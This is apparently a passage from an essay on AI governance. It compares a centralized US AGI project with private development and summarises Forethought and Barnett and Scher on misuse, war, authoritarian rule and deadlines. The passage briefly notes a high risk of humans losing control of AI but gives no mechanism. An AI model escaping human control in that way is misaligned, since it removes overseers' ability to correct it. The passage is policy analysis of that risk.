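Foreign competition would remain in any case. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that pooling computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause when it mattered. But China might respond by speeding up, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to stop, even with a longer lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that a purely national project would have more reason to hurry than an allied one with a clearer lead, although the national project might be the most secure against theft.

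In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a US national project with lightly regulated private development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both. They rate the national project as better on misuse, because fewer people would have the technology, but worse on war and the risk of lasting authoritarian rule. Forethought, though very unsure, also leans against centralizing, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Deadlines are secondary in both arguments.

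Having no rivals would give a state-run project extra time only if nobody announced an early date. A company can delay a release by a few weeks, often without the public knowing there was a date, and customers can use another company's model in the meantime. Unlike any one of the test reactors of 2026, a single national project would have no substitute, so a board that held back its model would make the president miss the deadline.
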